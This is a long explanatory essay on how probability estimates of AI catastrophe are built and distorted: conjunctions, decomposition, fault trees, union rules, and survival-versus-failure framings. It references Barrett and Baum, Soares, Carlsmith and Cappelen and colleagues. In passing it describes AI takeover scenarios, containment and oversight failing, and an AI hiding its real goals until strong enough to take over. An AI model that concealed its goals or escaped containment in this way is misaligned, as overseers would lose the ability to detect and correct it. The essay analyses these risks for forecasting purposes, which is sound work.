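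More experience with the individual events doesn't seem to remove the error either. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that this experience helped people tell more likely combinations from less likely ones, but their estimates remained too high. People probably make the mistake in different ways. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unrelated ones, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

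These results complicate the case for the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel gave direct estimates that were higher than the products of their answers to Carlsmith's premises, and they thought the number of steps might have made the products too low. But the physicians' overall estimates were also higher than their products, even though two steps give small errors little chance to build up. So when a direct estimate exceeds the product, the direct estimate may be wrong instead.

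### When decomposition improves accuracy

Most of these experiments test whether people's answers agree with one another. Other studies have tested accuracy, using questions with known answers.

The psychologist Donald MacGregor reviewed research of this kind in 2001. He recommended decomposition mainly for quantities that people are very unsure about, such as numbers in the millions or amounts in unfamiliar units. Someone with no idea how many liters of milk a country drinks in a year may still know roughly how many people live there and how much each drinks. MacGregor also warned that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction, and he advised averaging the results of several people and several different decompositions.

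In 1993, Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Thomas Mullin tested whether decomposition improved people's probability distributions for uncertain quantities. They found no improvement in accuracy or in calibration, which is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet MacGregor's first condition, because people are extremely unsure of the answer. But their errors often go in the same direction, and the parts are often no more familiar than the whole. The milk estimate works because people know something about populations and breakfasts. Few people know as much about how often a trillion dollars of AI damage would escalate into human disempowerment.

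Averaging over several decompositions is still practical. If one analyst lists the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and another lists the steps that every catastrophe requires, a pull toward the middle will tend to raise the first answer and lower the second. The two errors won't cancel exactly, but a large gap between the answers would be a sign that the format is affecting the result. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advised doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against everything else.

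### A language-model survey with only one of the parts

Language models would be convenient subjects for experiments on subdividing an event, because they can answer the same question in many formats. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models gave a figure from 3.5% to 15.8%. People disagreed much more when a 2023 survey put this question to 1,321 AI researchers. Their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

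Each model also picked the most likely primary cause from a list of four.

| Primary cause | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | 88% |
| Competitive pressure to use unsafe AI | 10% |
| Accidents and failures in organizations | 1% |
| Malicious use by people | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the models' answers, not shares of the 10% risk. Suppose every model put 40% of the risk on loss of control and 20% on each of the other three causes. All of them would then pick loss of control, giving it 100% of the answers. A cause can come first out of four with barely more than a quarter of the risk, so the 88% is weak evidence of how much of the risk the models would attribute to that cause.

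Kauk didn't ask for a probability for each cause, so the results can't show whether the models' estimates for the parts add up to their estimate for the whole. They do show that every run of the same question named the same cause in 72% of the combinations of model and reasoning setting.

A follow-up study could ask for the total in one conversation and for each cause in a separate one, so that a model couldn't adjust its later answers to fit earlier ones. The questions would have to ask about the *primary* cause, because a catastrophe can have several causes, and their probabilities could then consistently add up to more than the total. If the models have acquired the human tendency, their answers for the four causes will still add up to more than the total.

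They might also do so for the simpler reason that they have mostly learned that 10% is a normal answer to questions about AI catastrophe. A model that had learned this might give 10% for each of the four causes, which would add up to 40%. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect an average of what people have written, and in 18% of the answers, the model's explanation mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

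## Adding up several pathways that share causes

AI could cause a catastrophe through several pathways, and more than one of them could occur in the same world. Adding up their probabilities counts that world once for each pathway that occurs in it. The more often pathways occur together, the more this inflates the total, and a shared cause can make them occur together very often.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

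*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. In this scenario, people create a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and it grows into a superintelligence that gains the power to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research.

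An AND gate near the top of the tree joins six conditions: superintelligence of this kind is possible, someone creates a seed AI, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from causing harm. If any of the six is false, this particular catastrophe doesn't happen.

The second condition, the creation of a seed AI, has an OR below it. Someone could design a new kind of system, copy a whole human brain in software, or find some other method. The branch for new designs splits at another OR into AI with roughly human abilities across the board, a system good at AI research but weak at most other things, a system based partly on the brain, and anything else. The branch for copying a brain ends in an AND because all three of its steps have to succeed: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital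 description, and running that description as a simulation.

This example uses invented numbers to work back up the tree. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone scans a brain in enough detail by a certain date, a 40% chance that the translation works if the scan does, and a 50% chance that the simulation works if the translation does. By the chain rule, the probability of copying a brain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If a new design has a 30% chance and other methods have 5%, the probability that someone creates a seed AI depends on how often the methods succeed together. It is 45% if no two methods can succeed in the same world, about 40% if they are independent, and 30% if the less likely methods succeed only in worlds where a new design does too.

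Barrett and Baum's diagram has arrows from one safety measure, boards that review risky research, to every method of creating a seed AI. This is a reason to expect the methods' probabilities to be linked. If such boards work well, all the methods become less likely, though perhaps not equally. The boards might find it easier to stop a large project to imitate the brain than to stop an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

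Using the wrong gate can distort an estimate more than using a wrong probability. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but they restate this in the next sentence with an *and*. The AND fits their definition of containment, since either barrier would be enough to keep the AI from dominating the world. If the barriers fail independently with probabilities of 50% and 40%, the probability that containment fails is 20% with an AND gate and 70% with an OR gate.

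Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, later assigned illustrative probabilities to the six conditions. They set three to 100% for convenience and based the rest on a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom worries that an AI could hide its real goals until it was strong enough to take over, while Goertzel expects an AI to reveal its goals before it gets that strong. The other percentages are Baum and colleagues' estimates of what each position implies.

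| | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% |
| The AI doesn't give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% |
| Product | 51% | 10% |

Baum and colleagues weighted the two positions separately for each condition, according to how plausible they found the arguments, and got 25%. They thought this was probably too high, because nobody is certain to create a seed AI. Weighting the positions equally on each condition gives 26%, but multiplying each position's own numbers and then averaging the two products gives 31%. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, the gap arises because the numbers for one position, Bostrom's, are higher on all three conditions. The 26% is right only if learning that Bostrom was right about one condition would not change how likely we think he is to be right about the others.

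One decision can also affect two conditions in opposite directions. Isolating an AI from the outside world makes it harder for the AI to escape, but also harder for it to learn what people value. If isolation lowered the chance that containment fails from 50% to 40% and raised the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 50%, the product of the two chances would stay at 20%.

### The rule for a union

The probability at an OR gate is the probability of a union, the event that at least one of the pathways occurs. For two pathways,

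P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the worlds with both pathways twice, so we subtract them once. For three pathways,

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

The first three terms count a world with all three pathways three times. The next three terms remove it three times, so the last term adds it back. This rule, called inclusion-exclusion, works for any number of pathways, with alternating signs, but the number of terms grows quickly, reaching 1,023 for ten pathways.

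The hard and easy worlds from the first section show how much the overlaps matter. This time, A, B and C are three separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and any one is enough. As before, the world is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each pathway has a probability of 0.8 in a hard world and 0.1 in an easy one. The table sorts 10,000 worlds by how many pathways occur.

| Pathways that occur | Hard worlds | Easy worlds | Total |
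|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3,645 | 3,685 |
| One | 480 | 1,215 | 1,695 |
| Two | 1,920 | 135 | 2,055 |
| Three | 2,560 | 5 | 2,565 |

A catastrophe happens in 6,315 of the 10,000 worlds. The formula gives the same answer. Each pathway has a probability of 0.45, each pair occurs together with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.325, and all three occur together with a probability of 0.2565, so the union is

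1.35 − 0.975 + 0.2565 = 0.6315.

Simply adding the three probabilities gives 1.35, which can't be a probability. Assuming the pathways are independent gives 1 − 0.55³ = 0.834, which is about a third too high. When the catastrophe required all three events, the same assumption made the answer too low by a factor of 2.8.

The sum, 1.35, is the average number of pathways that occur per world, however the pathways depend on one another. A shared cause makes the pathways tend to occur in the same worlds, so more worlds have all three and more have none. The next table shows the chance that at least one event occurs for each of the four pairs of hard and easy worlds from the first section. Each event has a probability of 0.45 in every pair.

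| Each event in a hard world | Each event in an easy world | All three occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.091 | 0.834 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.797 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.257 | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.365 | 0.500 |

The same positive correlation therefore raises the chance that all the events happen and lowers the chance that at least one does. With two events, every percentage point added to the chance of both comes off the chance of at least one. With three or more, both effects occur whenever a shared cause, such as the type of world, makes all the events more likely or all of them less likely.

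A forecaster who discovers a shared cause needs to know how the events combine to tell whether it raises or lowers the total. Barrett and Baum listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, but they didn't know whether one successful measure would be enough or all four would be needed. They marked the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each possibility. If each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the built-in safety has a 6% chance of failing when one measure is enough and a 94% chance when all four are needed. If the measures always fail together, both figures become 50%.

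### How low or high the total can be

A forecaster who knows only the separate probabilities can still put limits on the total. It is at least the probability of the most likely pathway, because a catastrophe happens whenever that pathway occurs, and at most the sum of the probabilities, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017), in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*, note that tightening these limits requires more information. In the example, the limits are 0.45, which is the total if the three pathways always occur together, and 1, which is the total if every world contains at least one of them.

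Knowing how often each pair occurs together narrows the range a good deal. The probability of A or B is 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.325 = 0.575, and including C can't reduce the total, so 0.575 is the lower limit. B and C occur together with probability 0.325, so C can add at most 0.45 − 0.325 = 0.125, which puts the upper limit at 0.70. The true figure, 0.6315, is near the middle.

A cruder lower limit comes from subtracting all the pairwise overlaps from the sum, which gives 1.35 − 0.975 = 0.375. This is correct but no help here, because the most likely pathway alone already guarantees 0.45. For the upper limit, *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) gives a formula that also works for longer lists. With *n* pathways, the total is at most

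sum of the probabilities − (2/*n*) × sum of the pairwise overlaps,

which here is 1.35 − (2/3) × 0.975 = 0.70. In robot navigation, the events in the union are failures at successive moments along a route, and a robot that is off course at one moment will probably still be off course at the next.

When pathways are rare and independent, the sum of their probabilities is a good estimate of the total, because two of them will hardly ever happen together. Three such pathways at 1% each have a total probability of 2.97%, almost the same as the sum of 3%. People often use the sum for any rare pathways, but it can be much too high if they share a cause. Suppose the three pathways are possible only if international cooperation on AI collapses, which has a 2% chance, and that each then has an independent 50% chance. Each pathway still has a probability of 1%, but the total is now 2% × (1 − 0.5³)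 = 1.75%, so the sum is 71% too high. If the pathways always occur together, the total is 1% and the sum is three times the total.

### Factoring out shared early steps

Many pathways to an AI catastrophe begin the same way, for example with someone building a very capable system. Analysts can draw these steps once, before the pathways divide. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this in a tree with two pathways to extinction or permanent disempowerment. In both, "transformative" AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people (with probability *p*₁), and it then takes over the most important decisions (*p*₂). On one pathway, its goals conflict with human well-being from the start (*p*₃). On the other, its goals are good at first but later go wrong, and it can't or won't correct them (*p*₄). The probability of catastrophe is

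*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄ = *p*₁*p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃)*p*₄].

The factor (1 − *p*₃) prevents double counting, because an AI system can't start out both misaligned and aligned. If all four probabilities are 50%, the pathways have probabilities of 12.5% and 6.25%, which add up to 18.75%. Leaving out the factor would give 25%. The error grows as the probabilities rise. In one of Growiec and Prettner's pessimistic scenarios, the four probabilities are 90%, 95%, 90% and 90%, and the total is 85% with the factor but 154% without it.

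Treating the two pathways as independent would underestimate their combined probability. In the pessimistic scenario, their separate probabilities are 77% and 8%, which add up to 85%. Combining them as independent events gives only 79%, because that calculation subtracts an overlap that doesn't exist.

Factoring also helps when the later parts of the pathways can overlap. Consider a 50% chance that someone builds a very capable AI system, followed by a 40% chance of a takeover and a 30% chance that people misuse it to cause a catastrophe, independently of each other. The separate pathways have probabilities of 20% and 15%. Adding them gives 35%, and treating them as independent gives 32%. The correct total comes from applying the union rule only to what happens after the shared step:

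0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3) = 29%.

Growiec and Prettner write that they knew of no experts who had estimated the four probabilities in their formula. They chose values for their scenarios that roughly reproduce the totals well-known people have given in public, and warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. They also exclude accidents and deliberate misuse, so their formula doesn't cover the total risk from AI.

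### Sorting catastrophes into exclusive classes

Sometimes pathways combine in ways that a single branching point cannot separate. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) lists four ways that AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humanity and points out that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might then discover a way to make itself far more powerful. If each of the four had a probability of 10%, the probability of at least one happening could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

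An analyst can avoid this problem by putting every possible catastrophe into exactly one class and estimating the probability of each class. These probabilities add up to the total, with no overlaps to subtract. But the analyst needs a rule for classifying catastrophes that involve several pathways, and different rules give the same pathway very different shares of the risk.

The simplest rule is to check the pathways in a fixed order. Class A contains every catastrophe that involves pathway A, class B contains those that involve B but not A, and class C contains the rest. Another rule classifies a catastrophe by the pathway that finishes first. The table shows both rules applied to the hard and easy worlds, on the assumption that when several pathways occur, each is equally likely to finish first.

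| How we count | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every world in which the pathway occurs | 45% | 45% | 45% | 135% |
| Fixed order | 45% | 12.5% | 5.65% | 63.15% |
| First to finish | 21.05% | 21.05% | 21.05% | 63.15% |

Classifying extinction by the pathway that finishes first makes sense because extinction can happen only once, but the estimates then depend heavily on how the question is worded. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill everyone in 30% of worlds if nothing else did so first, an AI takeover would do so in 40%, and the two are independent. Both would happen in 12% of worlds. If each is equally likely to come first in those worlds, the pandemic causes extinction in 24% of all worlds and the takeover in 34%, which add up to the correct total of 58%. An expert who answers "30%" for the pandemic and another who answers "40%" for the takeover may both be right about what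 would happen if nothing else came first, but adding their answers gives 70%, which is too high.

Kauk used another rule in the survey of language models. Kauk noted in the prompt that the four causes could interact, then told each model to choose the most important driver. This makes the classes mutually exclusive but hides how the causes combine. If competition pushes a company to release a system it can't control, one model might classify the resulting disaster under competition and another under loss of control.

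### Why removing one pathway may save little

A list that gives each pathway a share of the risk usually doesn't show how much safer people would be without that pathway. Removing a pathway prevents a catastrophe only in worlds where no other pathway would have caused one.

In the hard and easy worlds, pathway A occurs 45% of the time and has a 21% share of the risk under the first-to-finish rule. Making A impossible lowers the total only from 63.15% to 57.5%, because it changes the outcome only in the 565 worlds in 10,000 where A is the only pathway that occurs.

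Growiec and Prettner's scenarios have the same feature, even though their pathways are mutually exclusive. The table shows what happens if researchers find a way to ensure that AI systems start out aligned, so that *p*₃ falls to zero and the other three probabilities stay the same.

| Scenario (*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄) | Misaligned from the start | Goes wrong later | Total | Total if *p*₃ is zero |
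|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" (50%, 50%, 50%, 50%) | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" (100%, 30%, 30%, 50%) | 9.0% | 10.5% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| "Chances Are Slim" (90%, 95%, 90%, 90%) | 77.0% | 7.7% | 84.6% | 77.0% |

In the last scenario, early misalignment accounts for 77 percentage points of the risk, but eliminating it lowers the total by less than 8 points, because most of the AI systems that would have been misaligned from the start are instead aligned at first and go wrong later. This result assumes that *p*₄ stays at 90%. A discovery that solved early misalignment might also help developers build systems that correct their own goals, which would reduce the risk much more.

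The same reasoning applies to a safety measure that blocks one step of one pathway. Sienicki and Sienicki write that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from its pathway, but that claims about the overall risk also require examining alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

Acting on a shared cause can reduce the risk more. If better institutions cut the chance of a hard world from 50% to 25%, the total risk in the example would fall from 63% to 45%, although every pathway would remain possible. Removing two of the three pathways would have almost the same effect. A measure aimed at one pathway can therefore reduce the total risk by more than that pathway's listed share if it also acts on a cause shared with the other pathways.

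The value of removing one pathway depends on the other risks, even when they are all independent. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two independent catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% gives only a 3.2% chance (4% × 80%). In one of their experiments, people divided an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three independent risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

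Removing one pathway lowers the total risk by less than that pathway's own probability. The difference is small for independent risks of a few percent. Removing one of three independent 1% pathways, for example, lowers the total by 0.98 percentage points. But the difference can be large when pathways share a cause, even if each pathway is rare. In the example where all three depend on a collapse of cooperation, removing one lowers the total from 1.75% to 1.5%, only a quarter of the removed pathway's 1% probability.

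### The AI Safety Camp map

In 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, a program for research projects on AI risk, published an interactive map of the debate about AI doom. The map is a tree in which users enter their own probabilities, so that people can see where they disagree. Users can also choose the danger and the deadline, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years.

The tree splits possible futures into those where AI makes a catastrophe more likely and those where it doesn't. It then divides the first group by whether most of the danger comes from a single AI system or from several. The single-system branch splits first by whether the system can represent the catastrophe it might cause, then by whether it expects its actions to cause one. For example, an automated missile-warning system could start a nuclear war without any concept of human extinction.

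The map describes the branches at each level as independent and mutually exclusive. Mutually exclusive events never occur together, so they can't be independent if each has a positive probability. Independent branches with probabilities of 60% and 40%, for instance, would occur together 24% of the time. The map also explains that raising the probability of one branch lowers the probability of the others, which describes dependence.

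What the tree needs is for the branches at each split to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. Their probabilities then add up to 100%, given the branch above them, and the total risk is

P(catastrophe) = the sum, over the final branches, of P(branch) × P(catastrophe | branch).

The map's authors do ask users for these two kinds of probability, and they require the branches to add up to 100%, so the problem is with the word "independent" and not with the structure. Someone who took the word literally could get the wrong answer, however. Take a user who gives an 80% chance that AI makes a catastrophe more likely. If it does, the user gives a 60% chance that most of the danger comes from one system and a 40% chance that it comes from several. The chance of catastrophe is 90% with one dangerous system, 80% with several, and 2% if AI doesn't add to the danger. The correct total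 is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 69.2%.

Combining the three terms as if they were independent would give 57.9%.

The first split has a more serious problem. The authors describe it in two conflicting ways, as a division by whether AI causes the catastrophe and as a division by whether AI makes catastrophe more likely overall. If AI lowers the risk from war and disease from 10% to 2% but adds a 3% risk of an AI takeover, it has made the world safer overall. Under the second definition, a takeover in that world belongs on the branch where AI doesn't increase the danger. Two users who agree about all the risks could therefore enter different numbers because they interpret the question differently. The authors acknowledge that the split is hard to define precisely and that they debated it among themselves.

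Early users asked why the map left out other questions, such as whether AI capabilities will suddenly accelerate, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Each of these shared causes would affect the chance of catastrophe on several branches, so a user who becomes more optimistic about alignment has to remember to lower that chance on every affected branch. Putting the alignment question near the start of the tree would make that change automatic but would also double the number of branches below it.

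The map also has a tool that shows how much each person's total would change if they adopted another person's estimate of a single number. In one example, person A gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if the danger comes from several AI systems, and person B gives 15%. A's total would rise by 2.2 percentage points if A adopted B's number, and B's total would fall by 2.4 points if B adopted A's. The effects differ because each person multiplies the 5-point change by their own probability of reaching that branch, which must be about 44% for A and 48% for B.

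The map does rely on independence where users enter ranges instead of single numbers. The general recommendation is to combine the ranges as if their errors were independent. One person's errors are probably linked, as with the estimates in Pilditch's network, so the total's range will often be too narrow.

### How a long list can inflate a total

The multiple-stage fallacy has a counterpart for lists of pathways. Someone who wants a catastrophe to look likely can list many ways it might happen, give each one a modest probability, and add them up. Each probability looks reasonable, but the total can be far too high even if the pathways are mutually exclusive and the addition is correct.

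If every estimate in a sum is 10% too high, the sum is also 10% too high, whether it has three pathways or fifty. In a chain of steps, those errors would compound. A long list inflates the total when people overstate each pathway by a fixed amount or won't give any pathway less than some minimum. The table divides a true risk of 10% equally among mutually exclusive pathways.

| Number of pathways | True probability of each | Sum if each estimate is a tenth too high | Sum if each estimate is 1 percentage point too high |
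|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 2% | 11% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 11% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% | 60% |

The last column is more realistic for rare pathways. Few people have an intuition for the difference between 0.2% and 1.2%, and 1% may seem a natural way to say "very unlikely". The experiments in which people's estimates of the parts added up to more than the whole suggest that such errors are common.

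The existence of many pathways to catastrophe doesn't establish that the total probability is high. People rarely add up fifty probabilities. They more often call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that any of several pathways would be enough, and leave listeners to infer a high total. According to the EA Forum entry on conjunctive and disjunctive models, the disaster is at least as likely as each individual condition. This guarantees only that the total is no lower than the probability of the most likely one. Ten pathways of 1% each could total 10% if they never occur together, or barely more than 1% if they nearly always do.

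A short list, by contrast, makes the total too low because it leaves out pathways. Forecasters can include more pathways without inflating the total if they estimate how much each one adds to the risk from those already on the list. In the example of the hard and easy worlds, the first pathway adds 45 percentage points, the second 12.5 and the third less than 6, although all three are equally likely.

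## Counting ways to survive instead of ways to fail

A forecaster can ask what would have to happen for people to survive, instead of how AI might destroy humanity. Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that survival requires many things to go right, and he puts the chance of ruin above 90%. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, argue that humanity has four main routes to survival, so ruin requires all four to fail. In one of their examples, the chance of ruin is 6.25%.

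The structure alone could produce a gap this large. As with Barrett and Baum's four safety measures, if four independent events each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance of ruin is 93.75% if humanity needs all four and 6.25% if any one is enough.

### Soares's requirements

Soares thinks that for humanity to survive, there has to be a way to use an early AGI to keep the world from being destroyed. A leading organization has to know about it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. Researchers also have to solve alignment, which means noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it, often without an AGI to study. The organization that builds the AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep the technology from leaking. Soares's risk estimate of more than 90% covers misaligned AI within our lifetimes and excludes deliberate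 misuse.

He expected readers to object that a long list of requirements can make survival look too unlikely, just as a long list of steps can make catastrophe look too unlikely. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate probabilities, and listing more problems can't lower it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

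For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement. Otherwise, it has an independent 20% chance of meeting each one.

| Number of requirements | Chance of meeting all of them | Product of the separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.00006% |

Soares remained pessimistic because he saw little sign of such competence. He cited the US government's early response to Covid-19, including its restrictions on private testing.

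### One event with two descriptions

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave a shorter example, using numbers that he said were not his own. To survive until 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). If each probability is conditional on the earlier requirements, the chance of survival is

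0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%.

"Not all the requirements hold" and "at least one requirement fails" describe the same event, by a rule of logic called De Morgan's law. The chance of ruin is therefore 100% − 22.5% = 77.5%. We can also calculate it by adding up the ways to fail, sorted by which requirement fails first:

0.50 + 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 77.5%.

Someone with a coherent set of probabilities gets the same answer whether they count ways to survive or ways to fail. If two people get different answers, they must disagree about the probabilities or about which conditions are necessary or sufficient.

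Carlsmith's reply was about which conditions are necessary. He pointed out that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a less competent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. The full calculation is

P(survival) = P(all hold) × P(survival | all hold) + P(at least one fails) × P(survival | at least one fails).

Soares's example sets the last probability to zero, which makes every requirement necessary. It also assumes that meeting all three guarantees survival. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when one or more requirements failed, the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 38%.

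A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay raised a similar problem. Soares's conclusion depends on the assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, but he never listed it. If humanity had a 95% chance of failing at least one requirement, but only a 60% chance of ruin when it did, the chance of ruin would be 57%. Soares acknowledges some exceptions. For instance, a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and people might avoid the alignment problem by first learning to copy human brains in software.

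### Whether the framing biases the numbers

Forecasters are not perfectly coherent, so the framing can still affect their answers. Soares pointed out that someone who assigns a 50% chance to each of six steps will put the chance of catastrophe at 1.6% if catastrophe needs all six, and at 98.4% if survival needs all six. He didn't think Carlsmith's positively worded versions solved this problem, because they still let humanity survive if any one of the steps toward catastrophe failed. He wanted forecasters to compare a list of what catastrophe requires with a list of what survival requires.

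Carlsmith found that suggestion helpful, but he thought some events do require more things to happen than others. His example was being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. A forecaster who gave that a high probability to compensate for the long list of conditions would be making a mistake. Carlsmith thought the task was to work out how many separate conditions an outcome actually requires.

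Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that framing the task as avoiding a catastrophe biases estimates of the risk downward. Players of a strategy board game often look for positions from which they will probably win, and the equivalent for AI might be a situation in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine a particular AI system and ask whether it would take over, so they give too little weight to how many companies and governments would all have to avoid deploying a system that would. Accounting for all of them might require very high probabilities, which people avoid because they sound overconfident.

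Having more developers can greatly increase the risk. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But if they all use the same safety methods, which work for everyone or for no one, the chance is still 5%. Lifland's argument is therefore strongest when developers differ in their methods and caution.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would involve too many other issues, such as misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems, and that his report could have emphasized this more. Lifland accepted that his own approach might make the project harder, but thought it important to work out which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

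### The four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues call each route to survival a "survival story":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

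To count as surviving, humanity has to last for a few thousand years without meeting "doom". Cappelen and colleagues use that term to cover extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't include a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their personal lives.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the calculation to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias, until one lands heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. They give these illustrative estimates of each story's chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

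| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

We get the bottom row by multiplying the chances of failure. For the alignment fan, this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. The caption to the original table mistakenly multiplies the chances of success, which would give the strong optimist a 65.6% chance of doom and the pessimist 0.01%. The table's results are correct, but in the text Cappelen and colleagues wrongly write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is the ratio of their chances of doom, and the ratio for survival is 2.9.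 They also give the chance of doom as 24% if each story has a 25% chance of success, but it is 32%.

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of success must also give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of working to bring doom down to 5%, since 20% × 25% = 5%. This shows how confident someone with a low estimate must be, but to show that such confidence is unreasonable, they rely on their arguments against each story. For example, countries in an AI race have reasons not to agree to a ban, and even a small chance that oversight fails can build up over thousands of years.

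For Soares's 90% estimate to hold, the four stories would have to average about a 2.6% chance of success, well below the pessimist's 10%. The comparison is rough because his forecast covers a much shorter period and leaves out misuse.

One tree can combine the two approaches, because each survival story may have several requirements. Suppose alignment works only if researchers find a method, developers adopt it, and it keeps working as AI improves. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, alignment has a 12.5% chance of success instead of 50%. The moderate optimist's estimate of the chance of doom then rises from 6.25% to 10.9%. A person can therefore agree with Soares that alignment needs many things to go right and still think humanity has other ways to survive.

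### What the failure of a ban tells us

The formula in *AI Survival Stories* follows the chain rule, because each story's chance of failure is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. For example, the moderate optimist's last 50% is the chance that oversight works in a world where AI has become extremely powerful, no ban has stopped it, and its goals are dangerous.

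If there is no ban, it may be because rival governments and companies can't cooperate, and the same rivalry could lead them to neglect alignment and oversight. The absence of a ban is weaker evidence of how hard alignment is as a technical problem. Carlsmith told Soares that the ease of alignment seems largely unrelated to how well society responds. But a technical solution helps only if developers use it, which depends partly on the same institutions as a ban.

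The next example leaves the chance of a technical plateau at 50%, since scientific barriers don't depend on good institutions. The other three stories are more likely to succeed if institutions are competent, and the chance of competent institutions is also 50%. The stories are independent within each type of world, and each has a 50% chance of success averaged across both.

| Each story's chance with competent / incompetent institutions | No ban | Alignment fails, given no ban | Oversight fails, given both | Doom |
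|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 70% / 30% | 50% | 58% | 64% | 9.25% |
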